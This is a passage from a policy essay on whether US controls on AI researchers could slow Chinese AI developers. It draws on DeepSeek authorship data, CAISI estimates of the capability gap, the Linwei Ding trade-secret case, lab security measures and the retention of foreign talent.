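A training program also contains more know-how than a circuit diagram does. It comes with hundreds of settings already chosen, so someone can run it correctly without knowing the reasons for them. This is like receiving the laser with the capacitor already in place. Someone who receives the program may still have trouble when they change the chips or enlarge the model.

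Distillation transfers a model's answers, which are a product of its developers' skill, rather than the skill itself. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using it aggressively against American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. Controls on researchers would not affect distillation, however much of it takes place.

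Competition among American companies suggests that people still matter a great deal. Meta had a huge supply of chips in 2025, but its Llama 4 models disappointed developers. That summer it recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. By September 2026, according to The Korea Times, Meta was among the companies whose new models ranked above China's best. It had also bought more chips and reorganised its research by then, so the recruits may not explain all of the improvement. Still, Meta already had plenty of chips when it made the offers, so it presumably thought the researchers' experience was worth the money.

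### Who trained DeepSeek's models

Many of the people who know most about frontier training work in the United States, where both US-person restrictions and deemed-export rules can apply to them. Google DeepMind's staff in London are a partial exception. But controls on people also work only if few people elsewhere have the same expertise. The best evidence on whether that is true comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model unsettled American technology investors in January 2025.

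In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a database that records authors' institutions, to look up the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their update, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), added two papers.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
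| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

American rules can do almost nothing to restrict the people in the third row. Few are likely to be US persons, and they did not train in an American laboratory. Of the 49 people with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Many were probably doing university research that the EAR do not restrict.

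A small group with foreign training could still have been essential. Thirty-one people worked on all seven papers, and the update lists only ten of them as never having had an affiliation outside China. The people with American affiliations were also the most cited in the pool. The core of the team may therefore have depended more on foreign experience than the totals suggest. However, citations measure academic influence rather than skill in running a large cluster.

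The data have errors that could overstate or understate the team's foreign experience. The 2025 study lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at a children's hospital and a pharmaceutical company, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes mixes up the records of people who share a name. That would exaggerate the team's foreign experience and perhaps its citations. But OpenAlex would also miss foreign degrees or jobs that produced no publications. The author lists also include people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance, who may know little about model training.

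Even with these errors, it is hard to argue that American restrictions can reach nearly all the necessary people. That may be true for a particular method that a few dozen people at one American company have just invented, but it is not true for the general skill of training a strong model.

### How quickly rivals catch up

New methods can spread quickly even when their inventors keep them secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many mathematics and coding tests, and published its method. DeepSeek had been working on related techniques before o1 appeared, and OpenAI suspected it of distillation. But merely knowing that the approach worked must have helped DeepSeek's researchers decide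 which idea to devote their chips to.

For the gap as a whole, the most careful public estimates come from CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that also tested Anthropic's safeguards. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

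CAISI then rescales the ability scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model with a score similar to DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

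On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap was about two months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on, so its figure is probably closer to the truth. It found a smaller gap for the next strong Chinese model, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, released in June, with one that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

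In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this to mean the gap had closed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it well below the frontier at hacking. By September newer American models had pushed it from third to ninth place in a widely used ranking.

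Later estimates disagree partly because some compare test scores and others measure time. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That was the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one test, which doesn't show how long the gap would take to close. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap could grow to nine months, and cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

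So Chinese developers seem to reproduce most American results within about four to nine months. Whether that counts as "soon" depends on what the United States would do with the time. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer.

### Chips or know-how?

The same gap can have different causes. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective computing, *E* = *C* × *s*, where *C* is the number of operations the developer can run and *s* is how much its methods get out of each one, and that *E* at the American frontier grows fourfold every eight months. A Chinese developer with a quarter of the frontier's *E* is then eight months behind. It might have equally good methods and a quarter of the computing, equal computing and methods that are a quarter as efficient, or half the computing and methods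 that are half as efficient. CAISI would measure the same eight months in all three cases, but even a perfect control on know-how could affect only the part of the gap that comes from *s*.

Other evidence points mainly to chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu had delayed releases in the autumn of 2026 because it had less access to advanced chips, after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting them out in Asia. Chinese companies had not suddenly lost their experienced staff. American companies were also improving quickly and making their models harder to distil, so chips may not explain the whole change.

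Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst credited Chinese progress to growing expertise and skill at fitting models to the hardware available in China. If he is right, know-how is helping Chinese companies make up for a shortage of chips. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was closest to the frontier in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, and further behind in pre-training, the long first stage on huge amounts of text. His view is harder to interpret, because Moonshot could have lacked either the chips for a larger pre-training run or experience of managing one.

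In practice the two shortages are connected. Engineers learned to handle PaLM's sudden errors only because Google had enough chips to train a model that produced them. Export controls on chips therefore also limit how much practice foreign engineers get, without requiring officials to decide who may talk to whom.

### How AI training differs from chipmaking

The restriction on Americans working at Chinese chip plants is the closest precedent for a control on AI experts. On its own, it probably had a modest effect on those plants, but a similar rule for AI would operate under different conditions.

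| | Advanced chip plant | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials see the help? | Often, because engineers visit a known building to work on large machines | Rarely, because an adviser can join by video call |
| Does the skill depend on particular equipment? | Often on one manufacturer's machine | On access to many AI chips, but much of it carries over from one type to another |
| How fast can a newcomer practise? | A wafer usually takes months to pass through the plant | A small experiment may take hours, though a full run takes months |
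| How long does the knowledge stay useful? | Often for years | Sometimes for only months |

Most of these differences make a rule on AI experts harder to enforce or easier to overcome. When American toolmakers withdrew their service engineers, Chinese plants lost people who knew particular machines and could get parts for them. If an American stopped advising a Chinese AI developer, the developer would not lose access to parts, and its staff could start testing their own solutions the same day.

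However, rapid change can make a control more effective. If a method gives its inventors an advantage for only six months, delaying its spread by three months preserves half of that advantage. An engineer who left a year ago is much less useful to a rival than one who left last week. A short paid break between jobs might therefore protect more AI knowledge than chipmaking knowledge. A licensing system would struggle to keep up, because BIS would have to describe a new method before controlling it, and rivals might have found the method by then.

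### When the experienced engineer is a model

AI companies already use models to write code, run experiments and look for faults in training runs. A model that does these tasks well turns some of an engineer's skill into something a company can copy thousands of times or rent out by the hour.

An American company that rents out the skill keeps control of it, since it can refuse a customer or cut off access. It loses that control if the skill is copied. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall them. But the best American models are better at engineering. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That test covers only one part of an engineer's work and doesn't measure the judgement needed to choose experiments.

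AI systems that do research could also widen the gap. A leading laboratory can keep its best model for its own use, let it study years of private experiments and run more copies than a rival with fewer chips. Nobody outside the laboratory would gain that experience, and an employee who left could take only a small part of it. In that case, officials would have more reason to worry about weights, chips and access to models than about where engineers work next. The laboratory's staff would still matter, because some of them could steal the weights.

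### Prosecuting theft

People can be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets whatever their nationality. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. He was therefore not a foreign person when he began copying files in May 2022, and Google did not need a deemed-export licence to show him its technology. The files described the chips, networking and software that Google used to train large models.

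Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account over about a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. During that time a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a document from Ding's company mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

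A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). In the ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, having found the usual range of zero to six months too low.

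Ding is appealing. In the meantime the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case shows that trade-secret law can cover someone whom the deemed-export rule misses. But prosecutors didn't bring charges until nearly two years after the first upload, which is a long time in AI. They also had files to show the jury. If Ding had left with only what he remembered, they would have had to distinguish Google's secrets from the general skill that any engineer may take to a new job.

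### Security inside the laboratory

Better security could have stopped Ding earlier. Prosecutors said he pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. He also had an intern use his badge so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. A system that detected unusual uploads, or compared badge records with travel, would have worked regardless of his immigration status. It would also protect model weights, which a thief can use without knowing how they were trained.

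A laboratory can go further and divide its work so that few people see a whole training recipe. This limits what one departing employee can reveal, but it also makes it harder for tacit skill to spread inside the company. An engineer may recognise a strange error because she saw it on someone else's project. If she can no longer see other projects, the laboratory may lose some of the advantage it is trying to protect.

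### Keeping the people

The remaining alternative is to make skilled foreigners want to stay. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, a brief from the same study of DeepSeek's authors, urges the United States to compete harder to attract and keep such people. The 2026 update reports that even among the 13 people who had spent at least five years in the United States, most left, and that 70% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China.

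These figures are weak evidence of how well the United States keeps researchers in general, because the study began with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers and so was bound to find many who had gone back to China. A Chinese researcher who stayed in California and joined OpenAI would not appear in it. A fair measure of retention would start with everyone who came to the United States to study AI in a given year and count how many were still there ten years later.

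Keeping foreign staff is a security risk, because any of them could later leave or steal something. Ding, for example, was an immigrant whom the United States had managed to keep. But excluding them is a security risk too. Suppose an American laboratory employs 100 Chinese researchers and five of them leave for Chinese companies each year. If a new rule bars all 100 from frontier work and 30 go to Chinese companies as a result, the rule has caused six years' worth of departures at once.

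The rule would also stop the 100 from learning anything new at the laboratory, which could matter more than the departures if their knowledge went out of date within a year. But the laboratory would have to keep inventing new methods without them, while 30 of them helped its competitors.
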